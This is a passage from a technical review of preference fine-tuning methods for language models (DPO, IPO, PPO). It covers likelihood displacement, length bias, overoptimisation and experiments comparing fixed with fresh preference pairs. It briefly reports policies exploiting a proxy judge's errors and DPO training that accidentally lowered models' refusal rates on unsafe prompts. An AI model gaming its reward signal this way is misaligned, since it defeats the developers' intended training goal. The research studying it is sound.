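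Their experiments, which used GPT-2 Large and a second model in place of human judges, agreed with the table. RLHF outperformed DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and DPO outperformed RLHF when they weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. With between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model was also more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially when there were few pairs. The models were small and the handicaps artificial. For a developer with stale data, the results suggest that the value of fresh answers depends on the judge that labels them, and that no amount of sampling makes up for a policy too limited to use the samples.

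Gopalan and colleagues showed that a limited policy can fail even when the data include every answer and the number of pairs is unlimited. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the initial policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the first answer more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO increases θ because the first usually wins. At θ = 0.1, the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.97. This happens even though every label is sound, because the dataset contains too few comparisons involving the second answer. RLHF with the correct reward would decrease θ.

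So it matters how often each comparison appears in the data, not just whether it appears. In the tabular case of the original DPO derivation, frequency has no effect once data are plentiful, because the policy can satisfy every comparison at once. A language model can't, so training favours the comparisons that appear most often. In an old dataset, these reflect differences that were common among the answers of an earlier or different model.

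Nearly all of these theorems also assume that preferences come from a single hidden score through the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy and colleagues note that this is unreasonable when a dataset pools many people's judgements. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The on-policy theorem of Kim, Yun and colleagues also assumes an accurate judge. They note that with a flawed judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences instead. On-policy DPO would learn the errors of a reward model trained on old pairs, or of a language model that favours long answers, as efficiently as it would learn the right policy from a perfect judge.

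## What happens to answer probabilities during training

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so researchers who want to know how training changes the probability of each answer track the winner and the loser separately. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both probabilities during the training of GPT-2 Medium, a small model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies.

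| Pass over the data | Winner's average log-probability | Loser's average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first and last rows, the loser's log-probability fell by 178 and the winner's by 61, so the margin, before multiplication by β, grew by 117. The loss kept improving while a typical winner became more than 10²⁶ times less likely. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally make, which exaggerates the fall. But it is common for winners to become less likely during training, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that report it.

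The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever the pair loses goes to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* and define it as a fall in the winners' average log-probability while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

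### When the winner and loser are alike

Razin and colleagues first looked for the effect in a simple setting. They showed a model a statement and asked whether it would say such a thing. After a brief round of SFT, they trained it with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one-token answers. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When OLMo 1B, a small open research model, learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. These figures are the largest falls within a run, averaged over runs. The shift towards the opposite answer was temporary. "Yes" had gained about 0.4 after five steps, but by step 25 variants of "no" had gained the most.

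This results from how a model scores tokens, not from long answers or conflicts between training examples, since the training data had neither. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the winning token's vector minus the losing token's.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). The step follows the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Adding half of that to the text's vector changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.5 and "Yes" by +1.5. If the probabilities started at 80%, 15% and 5%, they become 65%, 4.5% and 30%. The loss has fallen because "No" has gone from 5 times to 14 times as likely as "Never", but the model now answers "Yes" six times as often.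 The subtraction removed most of the meaning that "No" and "Never" share. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which this example holds fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that if training adjusted only the token vectors, the winner in a one-token pair could not lose probability.

For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the same analysis. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the text vectors at every position in the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

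$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly, or that the losing answer is longer. To test the score, the researchers ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by it, took five groups of 512 spanning the range of scores, and trained a model on each group. The winning answers became more likely in the groups with low scores and less likely in those with high scores, and the change in their log-probabilities was worse in every group than in the one scored below it. Edit distance, which measures how much rewriting would turn one answer into the other, did not predict these changes. Because CHES uses the model's own vectors, the same pair can be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

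Razin and colleagues showed how much damage this can do when they tried to train Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Each model was trained on answers it had just written, so on-policy data can cause catastrophic displacement.

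Pairs written by other models did not have this effect. DPO on them raised the winners' log-probabilities by an average of 54.6 for Gemma and 24.9 for Llama, and refusal rates did not drop. But every one of those pairs set a refusal against a harmful answer, and Razin and colleagues used a lower learning rate for them, so the result doesn't show that off-policy answers are safer. How the two answers in a pair differ probably matters more than which model wrote them. When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of the models' own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs, refusal rates rose. The winners' log-probabilities still fell, by 45.7 for Gemma and 27.7 for Llama, so they fell both when training made the models safer and when it made them less safe.

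### When the loser was already unlikely

The preferred answer can also lose probability when training pushes down a rejected answer that the model would hardly ever give. Ren and Sutherland (2025) call this the *squeezing effect* and attribute it to the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and one update pushes down a single token. With a step size of 1, the update lowers that token's score by 1 minus its probability. Each of the other three scores rises by its token's probability, so the most likely of those three tokens gets the largest increase.

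| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| B | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Lowering the probability of D, the unlikely token, raises only the probability of A, the most likely one. B and C also lose probability, although nothing in the data counted against them. Lowering the probability of A spreads the lost probability over all the other tokens. Rejected answers from another model, or from a much earlier version of the policy, tend to resemble D, so Ren expects stronger squeezing with off-policy data.

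DPO also pushes the winner up, and at the first token where the two answers differ, the side effects on other tokens cancel. After that token, the model is continuing two different texts, so nothing cancels the side effects of pushing the loser down. These effects spread through shared parameters to similar texts, including the winner. The DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, which should limit the damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, argues that the gradient often doesn't shrink enough when the loser is already easy to reject.

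Ren and Sutherland tracked answers both inside and outside the training pairs. According to *Learning dynamics*, slides from the Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, they trained on 5,000 pairs and generated extra answers to 500 prompts used as probes. During off-policy DPO, the probability of all these answers fell, while that of the model's single most likely continuation rose. They then ran SFT on both the rejected and the chosen answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers started with a higher probability. The decline during DPO was then gentler, as the softmax argument predicts.

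Fresh answers don't entirely remove the problem. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates new training answers at every iteration, and finds that a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update is still useful.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, reach a similar conclusion about unlikely losers by analysing the DPO loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the loser's probability, divided by its slope with respect to the winner's, is $-\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_\theta(y_l)$. In the worked pair from earlier, the trained policy makes the winner about 3,000 times as likely as the loser, so the loss is about 3,000 times as steep in the loser's probability as in the winner's. They infer that DPO gradually turns into pure suppression of losers, after which both answers become less likely and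 probability spreads to unseen answers. This argument overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts token scores rather than adjusting probabilities directly, and their appendix shows that the gradients on token scores have the same scale for both answers.

A small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers illustrates the argument. The winners' probabilities rose at first and later fell, while two answers absent from the data gained probability. The effect was mildest when winners and losers both started at a probability of 0.12, to imitate on-policy answers, and worse when either started at 0.02. However, the network was trained for hundreds of passes over the same few pairs, while a language model is usually trained for one.

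### The model's own answers and other people's

Yan and colleagues then tried four mixtures of data on two sizes of Baichuan2, a Chinese–English model. For the on-policy answers, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each maths problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The off-policy winners were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy losers came from a weaker model, Qwen. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token during training, and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two maths tests.

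| Winners / losers | 13B: winner | 13B: loser | 13B: full marks | 33B: winner | 33B: loser | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 32.2% | – | – | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
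| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

Before training, the 33B model gave each token of its own winning solutions a typical probability of about 70%, compared with 24% for the dataset's solutions. The 13B model trained on the 33B model's answers, which were close to the 13B model's style but not strictly on-policy.

For both models, Baichuan2's own answers gave the best scores and were the only data on which the winners became less likely. Yan and colleagues attribute these scores to the losers' probabilities falling slowly. The other mixtures don't support this explanation, since the 13B model did better the further its losers fell and the 33B model showed no clear pattern. The mixtures also differ in more than who wrote the answers. The dataset's solutions may omit steps that a model needs, and Qwen's errors may be too obvious to teach much. Probabilities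 alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would fall the same way under each.

There is a simple reason why a model's own answers tend to lose probability. If the reference model wrote them, then over a large sample their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

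which is never positive. Unless the policy memorises the particular answers in the dataset, winners and losers taken together must become less likely as it moves away from the reference model. Nothing of the kind constrains answers from elsewhere. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, apply the same reasoning to the common practice of running SFT on the winners before DPO. The reference model then imitates the winners, so their probability should be expected to fall.

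### How early quality peaks

Rafailov and colleagues measured how such falls in probability affect quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, at four points during the first pass over the data and again at the end of it.

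Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased, a pattern called overoptimisation. In runs with a weak KL constraint, the 6.9B models did best after about 25% of the data, then deteriorated as the divergence kept growing. No preference pair had yet appeared twice, so repetition can't be the cause. The 1B model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. IPO, whose loss has a target margin, limited the divergence better, and its largest model hardly deteriorated.

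They fitted the win rate with a formula from earlier work on RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the runs. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. If $a/b$ were 3, the best policy would have a KL divergence of about 55, and training beyond that would make it worse. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the hump is better established than the formula.

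Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the winners' log-ratios on held-out data and found the same hump. Quality improved as the winners became less likely, up to a point, and then declined. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. They could not tell which checkpoints wrote better summaries from either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

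All these runs used one fixed dataset, with no comparison group trained on fresh answers, so they can't establish whether newer pairs would have delayed the peak. Old answers are also not the only possible source of overoptimisation. RLHF produces a similar hump with fresh answers, because the policy learns to exploit the errors of a fixed reward model.

### Length as a spurious cue

Some of what a policy learns from fixed pairs is only loosely related to quality. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured this for answer length in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Winners average 79.6 tokens and losers 75.7 in HH-RLHF, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summarisation data. After DPO on these pairs, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them longer than almost anything in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

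The policy has extrapolated from comparisons between shorter answers, as a reward model does when it scores answers longer than those it was trained on. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is sensitive to length because of the method itself as well as biased data. The paper's correction shortened answers by 10–40% and improved performance.

Park and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward in the original RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation. This adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the β-scaled margin, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and α sets the size of the penalty. The worked pair has a margin of 0.7 and a gradient weight of 0.33. With α at 0.01, the weight would fall to 0.23 if the winner were 50 tokens longer than the loser, because length already accounts for part of the preference, and would rise to 0.45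 if the winner were 50 tokens shorter.

The corrected models wrote answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. At equal average lengths, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, were nearly 20% higher than standard DPO's on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Rafailov and colleagues found that the correction did not stop overoptimisation and might worsen it. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and in models held close to the reference model. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity to change relies on the simplest features available.

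### Holding up the winner's probability

A widely used remedy for likelihood displacement adds a likelihood term to the loss, as in SFT:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The constant γ sets the strength of the term, which keeps pushing up the winner's probability even after the margin is so large that DPO's own gradient has nearly vanished.

Razin and colleagues tested the likelihood term in their refusal experiment, choosing the value of γ that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. As intended, the term raised the winners' log-probabilities, by 20.2 for Gemma and 28.6 for Llama, where plain DPO had lowered them by 59.2 and 48.1. Refusal rates also no longer dropped. But filtering out the similar pairs raised refusal rates more, even though the winners' log-probabilities still fell. If that fall had itself caused the unsafe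 behaviour, the likelihood term should have worked better than filtering.

With stale data, the term has another drawback. It trains the policy to imitate the winners, including their faults, and the winners in an old dataset may come from a weaker model. Yan and colleagues saw a related limit when they weakened the push against losers by giving losers a smaller β than winners. With β at 0.1 for winners and 0.08 for losers, the share of full marks on the two maths tests rose from 29.9% to 30.1% and from 80.2% to 81.2%. Poetry quality peaked when the β for losers was near 0.08 and declined at lower values. The researchers suspect that with too little pressure on losers, DPO behaves like SFT and generalises less well.

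More recent methods also focus on the loser's side of the loss. *ACPO* (2026) applies an asymmetric constraint when training models that answer questions about images. Under standard DPO, the winners' implicit reward rose briefly and declined after about 1,000 steps, while under ACPO it levelled off and stayed high. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss because, according to its analysis, pushing down losers magnifies errors fastest where the loss curves most sharply.

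Weakening that push throughout training also has drawbacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the DPO update into its winning-answer and losing-answer halves while training Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback. Early in training, the winning-answer half moved the model towards the intended behaviour and the losing-answer half moved it away. Later, the losing-answer half helped shape the model's behaviour outside the training distribution, where a policy trained on old pairs increasingly generates its answers.

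## Controlled experiments comparing fixed pairs with fresh ones

To test whether fresh answers would delay such declines, researchers need to train two policies that differ only in the source of their answers. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 and then tested five explanations for the gap between the two.

### One loss, two sources of answers

People can't judge the output of every checkpoint of every run, so Tang and colleagues used models in their place. For each of four public datasets, they trained an 11-billion-parameter *gold preference model* on the human comparisons, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its preferences as correct from then on. One dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts, two are Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth comes from Chat Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

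The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the researchers used those pairs to train a *proxy preference model* of the same size to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. The online policies then generated two new answers to each prompt at every update, and the proxy labelled them. Both kinds of policy used the IPO loss, and everything they learned about the gold model's preferences came from the same pairs.

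Every policy started from an SFT model trained on both the preferred and the rejected answers in all four datasets. That model already wrote answers much like those in the pairs, so the offline policies began with little mismatch with their data. The experiment therefore mainly measures what happens as a policy moves away from its data.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because the same number of updates can change two policies by very different amounts. They used the gold model to compare each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline, a policy trained online on the gold model's labels.

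As the divergence grew, both kinds of policy improved at first and then got worse. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning can't explain the online policies' advantage, because the researchers tried three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths for the offline policies but only one setting for the online ones. However, the online runs used more computation, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

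### The same pairs in a different order

An online policy changes during training, so over a whole run it may generate a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset contains. If that variety explains the advantage of online training, a developer could get the same benefit by saving all the pairs from an online run and training a new policy on them offline.

Tang and colleagues trained a new policy on the batches saved from an online run. With the batches in their original order, the new policy should repeat the online run step by step, because it starts from the same parameters and receives the same data. In practice, the training losses agreed to about 0.1% for most of the run, then drifted apart slightly because of rounding differences in the hardware. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the pairs and changed nothing else.

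The policies trained on shuffled pairs did little better than the ordinary offline ones, except on Chat Arena, where they came close to the online ones. The ordered and shuffled datasets have identical coverage, so the coverage theorems alone can't explain the difference in performance.

Shuffling changes when the policy trains on each pair. In a run of 4,000 updates, a random order moves a pair by about 1,300 updates on average. Early in training, the policy may get two polished summaries of a kind it can't yet write, with a label that doesn't address its current faults. Near the end, it may get two clumsy summaries of a kind it stopped writing long ago. Half of the shuffled pairs come from a later stage of the original run than the new policy has reached. The test is therefore severe, because a developer's archive usually contains only pairs from earlier stages.

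When Tang and colleagues varied how much they shuffled the data, the results matched the online run under slight shuffling and dropped only when the shuffling was substantial. They conclude that on-policy sampling doesn't have to be exact. Later experiments with different refresh intervals measured this tolerance in numbers of updates.

### Pairs from a better policy

Random order also moves some of the online policy's poor early answers to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built a dataset without any poor answers. They used the online policy after its full 4,000 updates to generate both answers to every prompt, then labelled the pairs with the gold model.

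Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, even with 20,000 updates and a tuned learning rate. Training on the original dataset gave better results, although its answers were weaker. In theory, the best policy under the IPO loss should beat the policy that generated the data, subject to the KL penalty. But this result assumes the data source could produce any answer, and in practice a trained policy produces only a narrow range.

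With β at 0.1, IPO's target margin between the preferred and rejected answers is 5. If the SFT model would almost never write either answer, the policy can reach that margin while both stay very unlikely, so training may hardly change what it writes.

Two more datasets helped to show which property of the pairs matters. One paired answers from the SFT model with answers from the online policy after 800 updates. The other paired answers from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates. Both contrast weaker answers with stronger ones, but only the dataset that included the SFT model's answers worked well. It did about as well as the original pairs, which also resemble the SFT model's writing, though it was better on some tasks and worse on others. A developer who can collect only one round of data should therefore sample from the model that training will start from.

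*OffSeeker* (2026) uses DPO on fixed pairs to train agents for long research tasks, avoiding the cost of online reinforcement learning. Its SFT model attempts each task several times, and each of the two best attempts is paired with each of the two worst. This produces about 21,000 pairs, all from the starting policy.

### Better at choosing, worse at writing

Another possible explanation was that the proxy preference model judges answers better than an offline policy does. A policy can judge a pair by its implicit reward margin, choosing the answer with the higher log-ratio. On the relabelled pairs, offline policies chose correctly 60–70% of the time, and the proxy models reached 70–90% accuracy on their training data.

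Tang and colleagues found that offline policies judged the preference pairs more accurately than online policies but wrote worse answers. The online policies were right on slightly less than half of the pairs. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the pairs had little correlation with answer quality. A developer choosing between online and offline policies by their accuracy on the training pairs would therefore have picked the one that wrote worse answers.

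Online training did not optimise the policies to rank a fixed dataset. As a policy learned to rank its current answers slightly better, its answers changed, and the next update used the new ones. Tang and colleagues also tested whether policies could rank pairs of their own answers. None of them, including the online policies, did significantly better than chance. An ideal policy would rank these pairs perfectly if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so all of these policies were probably far from ideal.

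The dataset's preferred answers became less likely in every run, with the largest drop in the offline runs. Some drop was likely after SFT on the same answers. The large offline drop suggests that those policies often separated preferred from rejected answers by making both less likely. The offline policies still improved on the SFT model, but training only indirectly affected the answers they generated.

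Tang and colleagues also tested the proxy on pairs from successive stages of an online run. It remained more accurate than the policies, but its accuracy fell as the answers moved away from its training data. They think this partly explains why the online policies eventually deteriorated. Fresh answers only delayed the problem of old data, because the proxy labelling them had been trained on older answers.

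### Imitation and larger policies

If the contrast between winner and loser causes the gap between offline and online training, removing that contrast from the loss should close the gap. Tang and colleagues trained models to imitate only the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on summaries and helpfulness. On Chat Arena, offline imitation did as well as online imitation, or slightly better at high KL divergence.

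Under the imitation loss, policies trained on the winners in random order roughly matched the online ones. This loss has the same target in any order, which is the average winner in the data. A contrastive loss's effect on a policy's writing depends more on how likely both answers are when the policy trains on them, which may be why order mattered so much for IPO.

When Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same small proxy, the gap narrowed but did not close. On summaries and helpfulness, the shuffled online pairs became much more competitive as the policies grew, while the original fixed pairs caught up more slowly. The Chat Arena results were less clear. Even the largest of these models is small compared with current ones, so we don't know how far the trend continues.

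The study's main limitation is that it uses a model, not people, to evaluate the answers. This gold preference model was trained on ordinary human comparisons, so it has to extrapolate when a policy produces unusual answers. The proxy was trained on the gold model's labels, and both are T5 models. If they share errors, an online policy that exploits the proxy's mistakes may also score well under the gold model, which would exaggerate the advantage of fresh answers. A neural network's labels may also be easier for another network to predict than human labels.

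### Human ratings of online DPO

Guo and colleagues trained policies offline and online from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of a Google model from 2023. The offline policies learned from existing human-labelled pairs, while the online ones learned from their own answers, which the much larger PaLM 2 L judged. Three human raters then scored the final answers from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
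|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| SLiC-HF, summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

For DPO, the raters saw summaries from the best online and offline checkpoints, so the result doesn't depend on stopping the offline run too late. During training, as judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model, offline DPO's summaries became sharply worse at around 3,500 updates, and online DPO overtook it only after about 4,000. By update 3,500 the offline policy had processed 448,000 pairs, several times the number in the dataset, so repetition may have contributed to the drop.

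The online summaries were also longer, and raters tend to prefer long answers. Guo and colleagues therefore grouped the summaries by length, and online DPO scored higher than the other methods at the same length.

The judge changed as well, so these results don't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Guo and colleagues repeated the summarisation runs with smaller judges. The table shows how often Gemini Pro preferred online DPO's summaries to those of other models. RLAIF is RLHF with a reward model trained on labels from a language model instead of from humans.

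| Judge used in training | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO almost two to one. Human raters saw less of a difference, scoring online DPO 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. The offline policy trained on old answers with human labels, while the online policy trained on fresh answers with worse labels. On this task, better labels helped at least as much as fresh answers. On helpfulness, an online PaLM 2 S policy beat offline DPO in 59.4% of comparisons when trained with PaLM 2 XS as judge, and in 89.3% with PaLM 2 L.

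Another of their tests kept the answers fresh and varied only the judge. They ran online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the judge, which had been trained on PaLM 2 L's labels for old pairs. The resulting policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's direct judgements. So a large part of the advantage came from using a strong judge on each new pair.

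Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raise a similar doubt about AI feedback in general in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many developers use a weaker model to write the examples for SFT and a stronger one to judge answers afterwards. Sharma and colleagues attribute virtually all of the improvement from the feedback stage to this difference in strength. The same difference could have helped Guo and colleagues, who trained a small policy with a large judge.

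A developer can change what a live judge rewards by changing its instructions, whereas fixed pairs would need new labels. When Guo and colleagues instructed PaLM 2 L to prefer helpful and short answers, the average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and asking for "very short" answers reduced it to 40. The human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, still above the SFT model's 3.19.

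He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, kept the fresh answers but replaced the judge's choice between two answers with a numerical score for each. They fine-tuned the policy on its own answers, weighted by those scores. In evaluations with GPT-4 Turbo and MT-Bench, their method outperformed online RLHF and the method of Guo and colleagues. The scores also agreed with human judgements more often than the judge's choices did.

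### When the best answers are already likely

Fresh answers should matter less if the policy needs to change only a little. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using tasks in which they controlled how likely the starting policy was to produce the best answers. In some of these tasks they could measure answer quality exactly, without a judge.

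One set of tasks rewarded answers based on their length. In the first version, shorter was always better, so the SFT model rarely wrote the best answers. In the second, the best length was the average in the data, which the SFT model already produced. The researchers used PPO to train the policy against a reward model learned from preference pairs, and tracked the true reward by measuring the length of the answers.

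One experiment controlled the age of the answers by changing how many the policy generated at a time. Every update used 64 answers, so generating 64 at a time gave each update fresh ones. Generating 256 supplied four updates, the last of which used answers from a policy three updates old. Generating 64 or 128 at a time led to faster improvement than generating 192 or 256 when short answers were best, but the number made little difference when average-length answers were best.

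The researchers also made the preference data unlike the policy's writing by cutting 95% of the answers to much shorter lengths. PPO gained more from frequent sampling with this data than in the original task. Two other algorithms that learn from a policy's own answers showed similar trends. Both also did better with fresher answers when they trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, though this test used a reward model in place of people.

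Reusing answers for several updates was less harmful than these results might suggest. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's built-in limit on how much an outdated answer can affect the policy. A simpler method, which imitates the best of several samples and has no such limit, improved with two passes and got worse with many more.

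Their theory explains why a policy's own samples speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the ideal policy would give them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time. The table shows one update calculated with their formulas, using a step size of 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After imitating the ideal policy's answers | 49% | 33% | 18% |
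| After learning from the policy's own answers | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Ideal policy | 10% | 45% | 45% |

B and C are equally good, but B appears twice as often in the policy's own samples, so on-policy learning promotes it faster. Tajwar and colleagues call this *mode-seeking*. The policy quickly concentrates on good answers that it already gives sometimes, whereas imitation spreads the gains more evenly. However, on-policy learning does little to promote good answers that the policy almost never gives. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training mainly as reshaping what a model already does, since it "remains constrained by what the learner actually produces".

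### Pushing down losers as well

Offline DPO shares some of this mode-seeking behaviour because of the squeezing effect, which favours answers that are already likely. To measure the benefit of lowering the probability of rejected answers (the *negative gradient*), Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with training that only imitated the preferred answers, using the same fixed pairs. DPO did much better when short answers were best, and the two methods tied when average-length answers were best. DPO also did better on AlpacaFarm with Pythia 1.4B and on UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B.

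In these last two runs, the winners' probabilities fell for Pythia, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but rose for Mistral. UltraFeedback often pairs answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Tajwar and colleagues believe that the clearer difference between the answers, together with the larger model, let DPO raise the winners' probabilities while lowering the losers'. Their explanation fits the evidence that winners lose probability when they resemble the losers. The Mistral result also means that pairs from other models, which are off-policy from the start, don't always make the winners' probabilities fall.

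Fresh answers and the negative gradient worked best together. In the length tasks, the researchers also ran online DPO with a reward model as judge. When short answers were best, online DPO learned faster and ended with better results than offline DPO, PPO or imitation of fresh answers. When average-length answers were best, all the methods performed similarly. Stale pairs therefore do the most harm when training has to change a model's behaviour a lot, and they may be good enough when it only has to make existing good behaviour more frequent.

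### DPO against PPO

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared whole methods, so it did not isolate the effect of where the answers came from. It tested DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, and two collections of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. PPO did best on all four.

They also looked at the mismatch between the starting model and the pairs. When DPO on SafeRLHF started from a model trained on general instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's answers were safe. When the model was first trained on the dataset's safe answers, which brought it closer to the source of the pairs, the figure rose to 71.8%. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested this remedy for pairs from an unknown source. But training on safe answers also teaches safety directly, so the better match may explain only part of the gain.

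To reduce the mismatch further, Xu and colleagues recommend iterative DPO, with careful labels on the model's new answers in each round. On programming problems, however, iterative DPO still fell short of PPO, even though the researchers could label programs almost perfectly by running them against test cases. On CodeContest, their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems when it could submit 10 programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. The previous best result was 16.4%, from DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

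The test cases measure success directly, so a biased judge can't explain PPO's lead on code. The lead can't be attributed to the age of the answers alone, because PPO and DPO also use different losses. Xu and colleagues had also tuned PPO carefully, finding that it needed large batches, normalised reward estimates and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Tang and colleagues chose IPO partly to avoid this kind of confounding, because PPO's loss is designed for fresh samples and has no obvious offline version.

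### Later experiments

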